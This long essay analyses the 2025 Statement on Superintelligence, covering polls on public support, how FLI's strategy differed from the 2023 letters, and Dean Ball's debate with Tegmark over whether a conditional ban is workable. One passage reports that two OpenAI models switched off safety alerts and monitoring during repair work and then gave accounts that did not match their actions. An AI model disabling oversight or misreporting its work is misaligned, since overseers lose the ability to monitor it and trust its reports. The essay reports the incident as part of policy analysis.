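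These results are compatible, because people can worry about an outcome without expecting it, and "could potentially threaten" covers very small risks. Wording can also lower reported concern. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned and 45% were not (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Even the people most worried about AI may not have the Statement's scenario in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

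The Argument's poll also shows that such fears have little influence on politics. Just 6% of its voters put AI among their two most important issues. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, 25% thought so but left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it, which is hardly more than the share among voters in general.

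A survey in September 2026 found the same indifference. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues when 1,502 registered voters said which ones they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician known for wanting to regulate AI. He would surely have liked AI to rank higher, so his pollster is unlikely to have tilted this result against it.

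Voters sound much more anxious when asked only about AI. In May 2026, 40% told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But respondents can call any number of issues urgent, whereas a ranking makes them weigh AI against prices, health care and immigration.

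This affects how to interpret the 68% support for the Sanders bill. People who have thought little about a subject can change their minds once both sides campaign on it, and a politician who ignores them may lose few votes. Nearby data centres are the part of AI that voters do seem to notice. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% favoured them, and Common Dreams described data centres as a dominant issue of the 2026 election season. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on superintelligence.

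### Democrats and Republicans

Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally concerned about AI, but liberals are now more concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The parties now differ too, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

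The partisan gap on AI's speed may be recent. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly at the start of June. Less than four months later, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. The gap may have grown less than this, because different pollsters can get different results from the same public. But Trump has cited China in arguing against slowing AI down, as Ortutay and Sanders noted, and Republican voters often follow him on subjects they have not thought much about.

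Democrats and Republicans remain close on actual proposals. Data for Progress found 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in favour of the Sanders bill, and AIPI found party gaps of no more than six points on its main safety questions. Republican support for the bill would be remarkable if respondents knew that a democratic socialist wrote it, but it might shrink if they didn't know and later found out.

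### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these surveys are American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of research on public opinion, suggests that people in both the United States and Britain may be more concerned than optimistic, and it warns against generalising to the rest of the world. Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI in some respects. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of them thought AI's effect on society today was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most thought it was mixed. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

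People can be excited about AI without wanting superintelligence, and someone in Jakarta who likes translation software might be as wary of superintelligence as someone in Ohio. But if the "public" in the Statement means everybody, American polls cannot show whether superintelligence has public buy-in.

### Is there "strong public buy-in"?

Independent surveys in the United States also find that only a minority views AI development favorably. FLI's pollster classed 16% of respondents as supportive of superhuman AI, a figure one might distrust because FLI paid for the survey. But AP-NORC found that only 8% of adults thought AI was developing too slowly, or 35% including those content with the current pace. NBC News found that 34% of registered voters thought the benefits of AI outweighed its costs, while 57% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Quinnipiac found that 24% had at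 least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Blue Rose Research found the most favourable result, with 44% optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. This is still short of a majority, and people can be optimistic about AI without consenting to superintelligence. The popularity of AI products does not amount to consent either. Rutgers found that nearly half of the people who use AI every day are worried about it.

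Support for a ban is less well established. When pollsters present a ban alone, between 63% and 69% of Americans favour some version of it across several questions. The 69% figure comes from FLI's February 2026 survey, which used almost the Statement's exact words. But most of those results come from groups that want stricter rules or from pollsters on the left, and AIPI's experiment suggests that many people would accept strict regulation instead, at least for AI in general. Hardly any voters treat the matter as a priority.

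The Statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, so once a government has imposed a prohibition, a lack of public buy-in is enough to keep it in place. But getting a government to impose one requires voters to actively want it, and there is much less evidence that they do.

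## How did the strategy differ from that of 2023?

FLI's 2023 pause letter had mainly asked the laboratories to restrain themselves. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban, so it needed voters and politicians who would push for one. It also had a different mix of supporters, and it followed the example of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, a single sentence that had attracted much attention.

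| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though only a government could carry it out |
| Thing restricted | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | At least until both lifting conditions hold |
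| Who vouches for it | AI researchers, technologists and company founders | AI researchers, other academics and the heads of three leading laboratories | AI researchers, politicians, commentators, clergy and celebrities from left and right |
| Evidence of public support | None in the letter | One outside poll, in the press release | A poll that FLI commissioned |
| Form | Letter of about 600 words with references | One sentence of 22 words and a preamble | One sentence of 30 words and a preamble |

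Mowshowitz places the Statement between the two earlier texts, because it asks for more than prioritizing AI risk but does not ask anyone to pause now. That is true of its immediate effect, but in other respects the Statement is the most demanding of the three, since it asks for a legal prohibition with no end date.

### From six months to conditions

Companies could have waited out the six-month pause proposed in 2023, because it would have ended whether or not anyone had used the time well. Waiting alone would gain them nothing under the Statement, because its proposed prohibition has no set end date.

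The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had this idea well before 2025. In its 2023 pause letter, it wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Six months later, Tegmark compared AI to medicines and told Albergotti that a company that needed longer to demonstrate safety should have to wait longer. In 2025, FLI dropped the six-month pause and made the principle behind it the demand. The Statement also makes clearer who has to be confident by naming scientists and the public, whereas the "we" in the 2023 letter could have meant almost anyone.

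Signatories disagree about whether the Statement, like the 2023 letter, calls for a pause. One wrote in Asia Times that, unlike the letter, it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban". *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, an essay by a couple who fund AI research, describes the Statement as a call for a pause. Its conditional wording helps to collect signatures from both groups. But some who would accept a six-month pause will refuse a ban that might never end.

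Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement also sets no deadline. The letter asked for a six-month pause, and in September 2023 FLI had to announce that the six months were over and that no laboratory had paused. Without a deadline, nobody can declare the Statement a failure on a particular date, but its supporters also don't know when to expect a result.

### From GPT-4 to a machine nobody has built

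The pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Signing it meant asking particular companies to hold back their next models, and critics wondered which signatories would profit. The Statement doesn't restrict any product on the market, so critics have less reason for suspicion, and people who like AI products can sign it too. In the launch release, Hardin wrote that the signatories wanted controllable tools for specific problems "rather than slowing down AI development".

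FLI gave a similar assurance in 2023, writing that it did not want to pause AI development in general. Readers had some reason to doubt this, because the pause it proposed would have stopped every leading laboratory from training its next generation of models. The assurance is more believable in 2025, at least if "development" of superintelligence is taken to begin late.

However, the pause letter's threshold was easier to turn into a number because GPT-4 already existed, while superintelligence has no example to measure against. A busy politician can also easily postpone a law against something that doesn't exist.

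### From the laboratories to the state

In the 2023 pause letter, FLI wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories did not act quickly. The 2025 statement called only for government intervention. This change fits Tegmark's explanation for the first letter's failure, which he gave to The Guardian (2023): executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Persuading one chief executive achieves little in such a race, because he needs a rule that also binds his competitors. Musk's case also shows that a signature on a voluntary appeal can mean little. While calling for the pause, he was quietly founding a company to compete with the ones he wanted to stop, as O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

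Tegmark has also described a different motive. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that chief executives usually tell him in private that superintelligence is inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. Nobody can check these conversations, but if he reports them correctly, the executives want to win the race because they trust only themselves with superintelligence, and are not just trapped in it. They would probably oppose a law that stopped everyone.

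Tegmark hopes to get the government involved by first making the race shameful, using human cloning as his model. He told The World that cloning people could have made someone a lot of money, but that scientists and the public found the idea disgusting after much discussion in the 1970s, and bans followed.

The comparison with human cloning makes FLI's task look easier than it is. Nobody was earning billions from the early stages of human cloning, but AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence. FLI has to turn people against superintelligence while they use and enjoy the models built along the way.

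### From experts to a public coalition

In 2023 both organisations relied mainly on people who knew the technology. The Center for AI Safety divided its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included an American congressman, Ted Lieu, and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. But the message was that the people who understood AI best were afraid of it, and in its press release the Center described the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts", joined by scholars from other fields.

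Other experts could answer that they understood AI too and were not afraid, or feared something else. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) concluded that the reaction to the pause letter had revealed an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about future risks. Once signing a statement marks someone as a member of one camp, people in the other have a reason not to sign that has little to do with what the statement says.

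Tegmark told O'Brien that the debate had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". The signatories included Bannon and Rice, neither of whom is an AI researcher. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked who would have predicted those two names on the same letter, and called the dangers of AI one of the few issues on which left and right seemed to agree.

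FLI's leaders have said openly that they want to stigmatize the pursuit of superintelligence, win mainstream support and find allies in both parties. Other claims about their strategy are inferences. Journalists interpreted the signatures of Bannon and Beck as an appeal to Trump's movement, and the idea that FLI chose conditions because its six-month limit had failed comes from comparing the 2023 letter with the 2025 statement.

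### The public's consent

Polls played only a small part in 2023. The pause letter cited none. In its press release for the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety mentioned a recent poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. By September 2023 Tegmark was citing polls, and he told Albergotti that politicians only had to listen to public opinion. In 2025 FLI commissioned a poll, published it within days of the Statement, and made public support one of the conditions for lifting the prohibition.

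FLI had already made the democratic argument in the 2023 pause letter, writing that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Tegmark told The World in 2025 that creating a smarter species was "something everybody needs to have a say in". The pause letter cited the need for a public say as a reason to slow down, while the Statement makes it a requirement.

The Center for AI Safety recalled that critics used to dismiss the risk from superintelligence because the idea lacked mainstream scientific and public support. It took the wide range of signatories as a sign that opinion was changing, and the poll as confirmation.

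This is a fair point about public opinion, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is possible or dangerous, because a majority can fear something harmless. The poll better supports a claim about legitimacy, that companies are preparing to impose a risk on people who have not accepted it. That claim could hold even if the risk were much smaller than FLI believes.

### How common knowledge is supposed to work

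FLI took the sentence about common knowledge in its note almost word for word from the extinction statement, mainly changing the ending. The Center for AI Safety had written of people who "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", and FLI wrote of people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". This changed what the signatures were evidence of, from a shared worry in 2023 to a shared political position in 2025.

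It matters that the list is public. For example, ten legislators might all privately want to ban superintelligence. Each would speak up if she expected at least three others to, but each assumes that her colleagues think the subject is science fiction. All ten therefore keep quiet, which seems to confirm the assumption.

Now suppose that each of them receives a confidential letter revealing that the other nine agree with her. A legislator may still stay silent, because she doesn't know that her colleagues received the same letter and may think that each of them still feels alone and won't speak. If somebody reads the letter aloud while all ten are in the room, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so each can expect the others to speak. The reading changes what they expect of one another without changing their views on superintelligence.

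The Statement is meant to have the same effect on a much larger group:

1. FLI publishes the names of people who oppose a rush to superintelligence.
2. News organisations with different audiences report them. FLI's newsletter mentions coverage by Fox, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, among others.
3. Readers find someone like themselves on the list, such as an evangelical pastor or a retired admiral, and learn that people in their own circle can hold this view.
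4. They realise that their friends and colleagues have probably seen the same news, and they expect less ridicule if they agree with it aloud.
5. As more people speak, it becomes easier for the next ones.
6. Politicians notice that they can propose a ban without seeming eccentric, and experts start to draft one.

The third step is the best argument for a broad coalition. A Republican who hears that Hinton is worried learns something about computer scientists but little about what other Republicans will tolerate. He learns more about that when he sees that Bannon signed.

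The mechanism can only reveal opinions that people already hold. The polls suggest that many Americans oppose superintelligence, but also that few of them care much about AI compared with other issues. If most people who stay silent are indifferent rather than afraid of ridicule, the list will have less effect than FLI hopes.

A public list also draws attention to missing names. Some of the reports that listed Wozniak among the signatories also mentioned Altman's absence, so the launch made it more widely known that the heads of the leading laboratories had not endorsed a ban.

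### A goal before a plan

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Ball's criticism of the Statement in an exchange that Mowshowitz summarises. Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that they create common knowledge that people care about a goal and that specific plans can come afterwards. He also doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball feared, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

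Ball conceded that an analogy with the abolition of slavery made some sense. In 1800 someone could call for an end to slavery without knowing whether a government would free people all at once or in stages, or whether it would compensate slaveholders. If abolitionists had waited for a finished plan, nobody would have had much reason to write one.

But everyone knew what slavery was and could see whether it had ended. Ball made a related point when Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, replying that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz was not convinced that this was relevant. He is right that difficulty is no reason to keep a goal secret, but it does make it less likely that anyone will write a plan, and Alexander's defence depends on somebody eventually doing so.

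In the debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark defended the Statement by arguing that anyone who rejects it must think companies should be allowed to build superintelligence even without any real consensus that they can control it or that people want it. This argument is effective in a debate because it gives the other side something unpopular to defend. Tegmark is also strictly right that opponents of the ban would permit superintelligence in some cases where the conditions for lifting it are not met. But they can still support regulating it. Ball himself agreed in the debate that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy that goes beyond letting victims sue.

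### Do the celebrities help?

Prince Harry cannot speak with authority on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and his name may lead people to treat the Statement as celebrity news. The publicity caused some confusion. The World's host listed Barack Obama among the signatories, apparently mixing him up with Rice, who had worked for him.

In FLI's defence, only one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition is scientific. Hinton has authority on whether researchers know how to control AI. Walter Kim can speak with some authority about what American evangelicals would accept, which bears on the other condition, public buy-in. Celebrity signatories do harm only if readers think they are vouching for the science, and FLI reduced that risk by putting three AI researchers at the top of the list.

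A pollster could test how much the names matter by showing the Statement to randomly chosen groups. Each group would see a different list of signatories, with no names, only the scientists, the scientists and the celebrities, only Bannon, or only Rice. YouGov's 2023 polls on pausing AI are weak evidence that respondents may pay little attention to who is on which side, since support barely changed when the pollster mentioned an opposing view. But those polls didn't name the opponents, and Bannon's name could provoke a much stronger reaction.

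### Losing the laboratory chiefs

The absence of the AI laboratory heads is probably a greater loss. When Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, signed the extinction statement, they admitted that their own industry might endanger humanity. After that, nobody could easily dismiss outside critics as ignorant for saying the same thing.

FLI could hardly have included these people while asking for a law against what several of their companies were trying to build. It also didn't need them as much in 2025, because their admission was still on the record. Their absence avoided the suspicions about the companies' motives that the extinction statement had raised.

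The executives' absence matters more after the launch. A government can pass a law without the cooperation FLI needed from them for a voluntary pause, but wealthy companies can lobby hard against a law they dislike.

### Could the issue become partisan?

Ball has warned campaigners about negative polarisation, in which people take a position mainly because their opponents hold the opposite one. If voters came to see a ban as a Democratic cause, many Republicans might reject it for that reason alone. Putting Bannon and Rice on the same list is a sensible precaution against this.

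The breadth of the coalition gave only partial protection against political division. Bannon's part of the right was already fighting the AI companies and their allies in the White House, so Republican officials may see his signature as part of that dispute. Some people on the left may also refuse to sign anything next to his name. By September 2026 liberals were clearly more worried about AI than conservatives, though the coalition may have kept the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

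Mowshowitz thinks some people are deliberately trying to make AI safety a partisan issue and will use anything campaigners say against them. He considers it unreasonable to keep quiet because of such people. This is a good reason to speak out, but campaigners still have to decide which allies to speak with.

### Too many letters?

Harrison Dupré noted that the Statement was one of several such appeals since the release of ChatGPT. She wrote that the pause letter "pretty much did nothing" and left open whether the Statement would have any effect. One of Mowshowitz's readers commented that people were exhausted after some 20 years of hearing that every little thing was an existential crisis.

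Repetition may even work against the campaign. Each time the companies ignore a letter without consequences, it also becomes common knowledge that ignoring letters is safe.

But lists of names go out of date. Mowshowitz suggested asking the signatories of the extinction statement to reaffirm it, because he thinks many people's views on AI risk have become much worse since 2023. A new letter also gives people who refused an earlier one another chance to sign. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* is by a couple who had held off on previous appeals for a pause, hoping that the laboratories would make more progress on alignment. They signed the Statement after a month in which, they thought, AI had advanced far beyond what anyone was prepared for. They called signing a petition "a small act without any immediate consequences". They say AI's progress changed their minds and don't mention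 any other signatory, so their case is better evidence for repeating the appeal than for building a coalition.

Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did real damage. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, and he now regards his approval as a mistake. He believes the letter weakened the extinction statement, which he considers far better. He also says it gave opponents a "club" to use for years against anyone who worried about advanced AI, because they could claim that such people must want an immediate pause, when usually they did not.

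He gives no evidence of how much damage the letter did, and the early events don't fit his account very well. The heads of the AI laboratories still signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter, and the British and American governments responded within days. Tegmark believes the pause letter made people feel safe discussing the subject, in which case it may have helped. Both men could be right, since a letter can prompt discussion in its first months and still leave one side with an unwelcome label for years.

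The 2025 Statement would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI, so FLI gave its opponents less reason to call it a "Stop AI" letter, though Krishnan still did.

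## Is a conditional prohibition a workable demand?

Dean Ball has made the fullest case that nobody could turn the Statement into a sensible policy. He worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025 and helped write its AI Action Plan. He attacked the Statement on X soon after the launch, and in November 2025 he debated it with Tegmark on Shapira's podcast. Ball then worked for a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, but by June 2026 he had moved to OpenAI (Richmond, 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*). OpenAI has an interest in the question, but Ball had made most of his arguments before he joined.

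His case against the Statement has five steps:

1. A ban needs a statute, a statute must define superintelligence, and any likely definition would also cover systems that people want.
2. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
3. The law would therefore have to exempt somebody, who would then have a monopoly.
4. Other countries might not take part and could get ahead.
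5. A regulator with power over something as general as AI would end up protecting the industries that AI threatens.

A reader can reject Ball's argument about China and still accept his argument about testing. But his monopoly argument depends on the testing argument, because the law would have to exempt a builder only if someone had to build superintelligence in order to test it.

### Defining what to ban

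Ball expected lawmakers to draw the line a couple of models ahead of those already on sale. They would allow GPT-6, he said, and then decide that GPT-7 was "too scary". He had seen the difficulty of defining superintelligence in his own work on the Action Plan, whose many authors avoided the word partly because they could not be sure they all meant the same thing by it.

Trump has since made the term "superintelligence" even harder to use. In September 2026 he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. If officials use the term for AI in general, a ban on superintelligence could cover an ordinary chatbot unless Congress writes its own definition.

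Tegmark wants the law to list unacceptable harms instead of defining superintelligence. In a part of the debate included in *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he added that regulators would sort AI systems into four classes by risk. A program that translates English into Japanese would face hardly any requirements, while one that excels at designing DNA would face strict ones.

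A regulator would still have to decide which class a new system belongs to, but that problem of definition is smaller and more manageable, because an expert can test whether a model helps people make a bioweapon without settling whether it is superintelligent. Tegmark also mentioned a paper in which he and others scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. But that scale measures progress towards human-level ability, and he is most worried about what comes after that level.

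OpenAI's leaders now seem to think that someone can draw such lines. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Companies could not keep to such an agreement without a shared measure of how smart their systems are, and if they can find one, legislators can use it too.

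#### Ball's harmless mathematician

Ball expected his useful but harmless system, which excels at mathematics, programming and law, by about 2030, but the mathematical ability was arriving sooner. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. Much of mathematics remains unsolved, but Ball's date looks too late, if anything.

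It is harder to judge whether such a system is harmless, because the models that prove theorems are general models with other skills. In June 2026 the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, as Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). By July, Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

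OpenAI disclosed two incidents from October for which it had no good explanation, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026). Its models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair computer systems, and then gave answers that did not match what they had done.

None of this refutes Ball, who claimed only that his system need not pose the extreme risks Tegmark fears, and no AI has taken over a country. But the example suggests that lawmakers can't easily permit an AI that does mathematics and forbid one that hacks, because the same model may do both.

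A ban based on the Statement's context note would not have covered the models of late 2026, which still do much ordinary professional work badly. Tegmark's licensing rules probably would have, because they regulate dangerous abilities at any level of general intelligence. Ball's worry about losing useful systems therefore applies more to Tegmark's proposal than to the sentence people signed.

### Testing something that doesn't exist

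Ball said that researchers cannot study the safety of superintelligence "speculatively". They have to build much of it and put it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, they can never gather the evidence that would lift the ban.

In the exchange on X that Mowshowitz summarised, Simeon replied that people can prove a technology safe before they build it. Tegmark gave the nuclear reactor as an example, but engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from well-understood physics and long experience with earlier reactors. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI much smarter than people would behave. This is Ball's strongest point, and Mowshowitz shares his doubts about proving safety in advance.

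Researchers can still learn something from weaker systems, and Ball's own change of mind is an example. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill about AI that could help cause extreme cyberattacks or biological disasters. He wasn't convinced that training ever larger language models would produce such abilities, but he said he would reconsider if a model showed deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI released such a model, o1, at about the time the governor vetoed the bill. o1 was much better at biology and hacking than its predecessors, and a year later Ball supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

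Ball told this story to show that good rules follow from evidence about real models, but it also shows how long such rules take to make. The warning came from a model that turned out not to be catastrophic, and California then needed about a year to pass a law that Ball could support. If an intelligence explosion took only months, a law made this way would come too late.

Ball told Tegmark that if Tegmark's side could write an empirical test that would reassure them, they wouldn't need a law. They could "make it an eval", meaning a standard evaluation of a model's behaviour, and he more or less promised that the laboratories would run it if enough credible people supported it. Instead of proposing a test, Tegmark answered that companies should have to make the case for safety themselves, because outsiders cannot foresee every way in which a product might do harm. That is a reasonable rule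 about who bears the burden of proof, but Ball had asked what would meet that burden, and Tegmark's best answer was that independent experts would know.

### The exempted builder

In his original post, which the Marketing AI Institute discusses, Ball concluded that a ban would need a "sanctioned venue and institution" for developing superintelligence legally. A group of governments would presumably run it. Governments already have armies and police, and Ball did not want them to have the only superintelligence as well.

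In the debate he said he feared tyranny more than defeat by China. He imagined a state run by a few people who control an instrument of violence, where a middle class lives off legal privileges and a large underclass has little say over its own life. He thought many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this substantially more likely.

Simeon objected that governments ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power. Human cloning is a good example, since governments can forbid it without authorising anyone to do it. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, lists human cloning among existing red lines when he discusses the Statement.

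However, nobody is running a programme to find out when the ban on cloning can end. The Statement's prohibition has conditions, so somebody has to produce the evidence that they are met. Ball would have kept quiet about a flat "never", probably because a permanent ban would not need to exempt anyone to build superintelligence.

Mowshowitz thought that if the only way to stop a rush to superintelligence is a global body with unchecked power, and Ball rejects that body, then Ball has to accept the unattractive alternative that someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Mowshowitz did not believe that these were the only two choices. Kokotajlo answered more modestly that the Statement is not a detailed policy proposal and that "much work remains to be done".

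A monopoly could also arise without a ban. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu summarises them as an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Altman preferred the agency and opposed the single company, but said OpenAI had to keep its competitive edge in the meantime. The merger and the single company would each concentrate the technology in one organisation, and neither requires a government ban. Ball may reasonably fear a monopoly created by law, but he has to show that it is more likely or worse than one created by the race between companies.

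#### A voluntary scheme that wasn't

Events in the United States have given Ball some support. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit their most capable models to the government before release. The Federation of American Scientists describes the scheme as voluntary, with a review of up to 30 days, and notes that the order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to identify which models qualify, as Reddy explained in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

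Within weeks the government had used the scheme to influence the release of two leading models, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Only a small group of American companies could use GPT-5.6 at first. Ball argued in the same essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the order had in effect set up compulsory licensing. According to Richmond, Ball also warned that about 15 people were improvising the rules, and that intelligence agencies could come to control who gets access to frontier AI.

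This is close to what Ball had predicted, though a security scare caused it, not a ban. The episode is also an argument for a proper licensing law. Officials decided who could use a model even under an order that forbade licensing. A statute could at least make the criteria public, set deadlines and allow companies to appeal.

### Rivals abroad

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an article in the online magazine Mindplex, makes the common objection that a Western ban would hand China a monopoly on superintelligence, while North Korea, terrorists and criminals worked on their own versions. Ball was more cautious. He doubted that a ban could win the international cooperation it needed, and he thought the United States would seriously harm itself by slowing down while others did not. But this was not his main argument, and he said that Chinese dominance was "not the worst possible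 thing".

Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which he thinks countries can win with controllable tools. The other, which he calls a "suicide race", is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to stay out of the second race because he thinks it would never let a company build something that might overthrow it.

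As evidence that China's Communist Party values control, Tegmark repeated a story he had heard from Musk. Musk said he told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country instead of the party. They looked unhappy, and within a month, Tegmark said, China had issued its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and the timing proves little, because Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms had already taken effect in 2022. Tegmark's general point about the party is much more plausible than the anecdote.

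A government that values control will avoid a superintelligence it thinks it can't control, but that may not be enough, because it could misjudge what it can control. Its engineers might tell it they have solved the control problem, just as Western executives tell Tegmark that only they can build superintelligence safely.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, acknowledged in his introduction to the debate that a unilateral ban carries competitive risks that are hard to dismiss. He also confirmed that the chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, had signed, which is a small sign that Chinese developers are not all eager to race. Chesterman thinks that prohibition offers "moral clarity but practical difficulty", because banned research may continue in secret or move abroad. These risks are good reasons to want a ban that covers several countries.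 The Statement allows for such a ban, and treaty drafters have to specify how inspectors would enforce it.

### Who would capture the regulator?

Ball's last step concerns domestic politics. An AI model can affect almost every trade, so an agency that approves models would have power over those trades too. He predicted that voters and lobbyists would not let the agency confine itself to catastrophes. Someone would soon add a rule that models must not cause job losses, and any profession that felt threatened could use it to keep AI out of its field.

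Ball illustrated this with two imaginary votes. If the Supreme Court had to decide whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not worry much, because he expected a unanimous "no" even for GPT-7. But if a panel of union representatives and other interested parties had to decide whether GPT-7 would be good for the economy, it might well block a useful product.

Tegmark said he "totally" agreed this could happen. He said he would be very happy to begin with a single light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. Their positions were now quite close. Ball did not support even the Supreme Court version, but he had just said its results wouldn't trouble him.

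Ball may have underestimated how well a narrow rule can stay narrow. Executive Order 14409 covers only models that pass a threshold for hacking ability, and nobody has yet turned it into a jobs programme. But the order is less than a year old, and agencies tend to expand over decades.

Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even voluntary review could favour established developers. In September 2025, Ball told the podcaster Wiblin that hasty rules could leave AI policy in the hands of bodies captured by AI interests. An agency under pressure from both truck drivers and OpenAI would not necessarily serve either, but it would be hard to run well.

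Ball also worried that rules outlast the knowledge behind them. The FDA approves drugs by testing them on large groups, an approach from a time when doctors thought of each disease as one thing. Many cancers now seem to differ from patient to patient, and treatments designed for one person fit the system badly. Ball did not want to abolish the FDA, but he expected a regulator founded in 2025 to preserve that year's mistaken ideas about AI in the same way. Labenz also dislikes the comparison with the FDA, but he would accept such an agency ("hold my nose") if nothing better were available.

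### When one mistake is final

Ball prefers to regulate AI the way Americans have regulated most technologies. People use a product, some of them get hurt, courts make the manufacturer pay, and standards gradually develop from that experience. Governments can also protect the points where software meets the physical world. Ball worked on rules that would require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous viruses. Such a rule protects people no matter which AI designed the virus.

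Tegmark accepts this method for fire and for cars, which got seatbelts and speed limits after many people had died. He argued that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that people cannot recover from the first mistake. No country, he said, lets shops sell hydrogen bombs and waits to see what happens, and he put superintelligence in the same category. When Ball said that the developer of a harmful system would be liable for damages, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?"

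Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with such a case, but he questioned whether it was realistic. He did not think anyone had explained convincingly how AI would cause extinction, and he trusted the laboratories not to release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known about the harm.

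They also disagreed about speed. Ball pointed out that every major technology helps to improve itself, as when people use iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and that none of these loops has accelerated out of control. Tegmark agreed, but said that people had always been part of the loop and had kept it slow. By contrast, a nuclear chain reaction, which has no human step, is over almost at once.

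Shapira asked both men for their "p(doom)", the probability of an extinction-scale catastrophe without further regulation. Ball said about 0.01%, and Tegmark said over 90%. Neither number deserves much weight. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made his up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Still, even a 0.01% chance of everyone dying amounts to roughly 800,000 expected deaths, enough to justify a fairly expensive precaution. Ball would weigh that against the cures and wealth that a regulator might delay.

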